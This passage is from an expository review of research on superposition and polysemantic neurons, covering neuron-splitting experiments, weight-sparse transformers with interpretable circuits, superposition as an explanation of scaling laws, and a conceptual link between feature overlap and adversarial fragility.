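*Cᵢ* = (*wᵢ* · *wᵢ*)² / Σ(*wᵢ* · *wⱼ*)²,

where the sum runs over all features *j*, including *i*. A feature with a direction to itself has a capacity of 1, and two equally strong features on one direction have 0.5 each. For eight clauses, the total rose from 3.9 to 7.0 after splitting by clause and to 6.8 after random splitting. Some of this rise follows from the procedure itself, since clauses whose inputs go to different neurons can't overlap. The similar totals for the two kinds of split also show that capacity misses something that affects accuracy.

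The neurons that performed best in this task were monosemantic for clauses but strongly nonlinear in their four inputs, like the earlier unit that responds only to text containing both poetry and dice. So the experiment is evidence against having one neuron respond to several unrelated combinations, but not against having neurons respond to combinations.

#### Images, and what the extra neurons do

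The features in photographs are unknown, so Kong and colleagues grouped the inputs by similarities among their weights. For most of their image tasks, this worked no better than splitting the inputs at random. They also tested a control in which the copies of a neuron received random inputs that could overlap. The table gives accuracy on 100 classes of photographs that a fixed CLIP network had converted into numbers.

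| Neurons before splitting | Not split | Random split, separate inputs | Random split, overlapping inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.8% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 64 | 78.6% | 78.8% | 78.1% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.1% |

The large gains are in the top two rows, and the control achieved all or most of them. This suggests that in very narrow layers, having more neurons matters more than keeping their inputs apart. Kong and colleagues emphasize that separate inputs matter, because from 32 neurons upwards the control did worse than the unsplit network.

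Those gains may also come from higher dimensionality. Four neurons can produce at most four dimensions of activity, which is very few for a readout that has to separate 100 classes. Splitting the neurons raises this limit, much as nonlinear mixing does in the theory of prefrontal neurons. Kong and colleagues instead attribute the gains to reduced interference between features. Both explanations fit their finding that splitting helps more when there are more classes. With ten neurons, a random split added 0.8 percentage points for 40 classes and 5.9 for 100.

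Random splitting didn't always match the grouped version. In one experiment, a convolutional network learned its own features from the photographs and passed 512 numbers to a layer of eight neurons. Grouped splitting raised accuracy from 1% to 42.3%, but random splitting raised it to only 14.9%. Since 1% is chance level, the unsplit network had probably hardly trained, so the comparison is weak evidence about mixing in a network that works.

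All of these networks were small, and none was a transformer, the design behind most language models.

### Readable circuits and what they cost

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformer language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many computations.

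To measure how readable a model was, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still perform it with everything else frozen at its average activity, then counted the connections among those components. At equal training loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense ones.

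The counting method may exaggerate this difference. The search removed components rather than individual connections, so the circuit from a dense model includes every weight between the remaining components, however unimportant. But the sparse circuits also passed a causal test, in which freezing the rest of the model left task performance intact and removing only the circuit severely reduced it.

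The circuit for quotation marks had 12 components and nine connections. One signal in an early layer detected an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. Another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, used the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to choose the closing one. The second signal resembles the earlier example of two features sharing one dimension.

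Making a model sparser without changing its total size shrank its circuits but raised its loss. When Gao and colleagues instead kept the number of nonzero weights constant and made the model larger, both the loss and the circuits improved. Kong and colleagues saw the same pattern in their small networks.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems, and they had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

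Even so, in the more complex tasks, concepts were spread over several polysemantic components, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues offer two explanations. A little superposition across small groups of components may be better than none, or the models may have been too narrow. The two explanations have different implications for whether mixing is functional, and experiments with much wider sparse models could distinguish between them.

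*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these transformers have a meaning of their own, far more than in dense models. In a dense model, the same weight can play a different part in each of many circuits.

### The same comparison on different budgets

Sorting the results by what the researchers held constant removes much of the apparent disagreement.

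| Held constant | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons and weights | Less class selectivity (Leavitt and Morcos) | Accuracy rose in one network and hardly changed in two |
| Neurons and weights | More class selectivity (Leavitt and Morcos) | Accuracy fell |
| Neurons and weights | More monosemantic neurons (Jermyn and colleagues) | Loss was equal or slightly higher with few neurons, lower with many |
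| Nonzero weights | More neurons, each with fewer inputs (Kong and colleagues) | Accuracy rose, mostly in narrow layers |
| Nonzero weights | Larger, sparser model (Gao and colleagues) | Loss fell and circuits shrank |
| Total weights | More weights set to zero (Gao and colleagues) | Loss rose and circuits shrank |
| Loss | Sparse instead of dense model (Gao and colleagues) | Circuits shrank but computation rose steeply |

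Mixing can therefore be the best use of a fixed number of neurons and still perform worse than a larger number of sparser ones. Jermyn and colleagues found signs of both in a single task. The more mixed networks did slightly better with 256 to 512 neurons and worse with more, so whether polysemantic units seem useful in this task depends on the layer widths tested.

Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation that wide layers need by giving each neuron a random subset of the connections, but even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that dense layers did better for the same amount of computation. Their task may be unusually hard for sparsely connected neurons. The random projection spreads every feature over all 64 inputs, so a neuron with few inputs receives only part of each feature, whereas a clause in the logical task depends on just four inputs.

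Two networks with the same number of nonzero weights can still differ in complexity. In a sparse network, the positions of the nonzero weights also carry information. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording the positions takes about 11 bits per nonzero weight, which is comparable to storing the weight's value. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights can represent more functions. The larger model's advantage is much smaller for Kong and colleagues' networks, because splitting a neuron in two adds only one bit per weight.

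### Superposition and the benefit of width

Language models' loss falls in a regular way as the models get larger. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that superposition, in which features overlap, explains this regularity.

One study compares two regimes in a small model network. With weak superposition, a layer represents only the most frequent features, so the loss comes from the features it leaves out. Suppose the frequency of the *i*th most common feature is proportional to *i*⁻ᵃ, and each omitted feature adds to the loss in proportion to its frequency. A layer of width *m* then has a loss roughly proportional to *m*¹⁻ᵃ. Doubling the width lowers the loss by 29% if *a* is 1.5, but by only 7% if *a* is 1.1.

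With strong superposition, the layer represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. The squared overlap between two random directions in *m* dimensions averages 1/*m*, which is 0.01 for 100 dimensions and 0.005 for 200. Doubling the width therefore halves the loss, and Liu, Liu and Gore found that this held for a wide range of feature frequencies. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, state a stricter condition, requiring the frequencies to be sufficiently balanced.

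Liu, Liu and Gore report that four families of openly available language models show strong superposition and match the predictions of their small model. This is weaker evidence than the training experiments, because nobody varied the amount of superposition in those language models while holding the rest constant. The theory predicts an inverse relation between loss and width, but that relation could have other causes, since wider models usually also have more layers and more training data.

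Making a transformer wider can also require making it shallower. Sun and colleagues note that the number of weights grows roughly as depth times the square of width, so a designer who doubles the width without adding weights has to remove three quarters of the layers. Less interference within each layer may not make up for the lost depth.

### Overlapping features and adversarial attacks

Interference may also make a network more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an input that cause a wrong output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* lists this vulnerability among the phenomena that superposition might explain, and cites Stevinson and colleagues (2026) and Gorton and Lewis (2025) on the connection.

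A simple calculation shows how the two could be related. Suppose a layer represents 1,000 features along random directions in 100 dimensions, and a readout takes a weighted sum along the direction of one of them. If every feature had its own dimension, only a change in that feature would affect the sum. With overlap, each of the other 999 features also affects it a little, and an attacker can change all of them at once so that their effects add up. For a total change of the same size, measured as the square root of the summed squares, the attacker can move the readout

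√(1 + 999/100) ≈ 3.3

times as far. Ordinary inputs rarely line up in this way, since only a few features are present at a time and their effects partly cancel. A network can therefore perform well on normal data and still be fragile.

The calculation unrealistically lets the attacker adjust every feature separately, and a threshold after the sum would suppress some of the effect. The result makes the link plausible but doesn't show that overlap is the main reason real attacks work. A direct test would reduce the overlap in a network, keep ordinary accuracy the same, and then attack both the original and the changed version. The training experiments above measured accuracy and loss on ordinary test inputs, so they don't show whether less mixed networks are more robust.

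Readable units do not guarantee robustness either. Gao and colleagues traced a circuit that determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates nested lists. The researchers correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close nested lists incorrectly. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. The error comes from the averaging, so it would remain even if every unit in the circuit had a single meaning.
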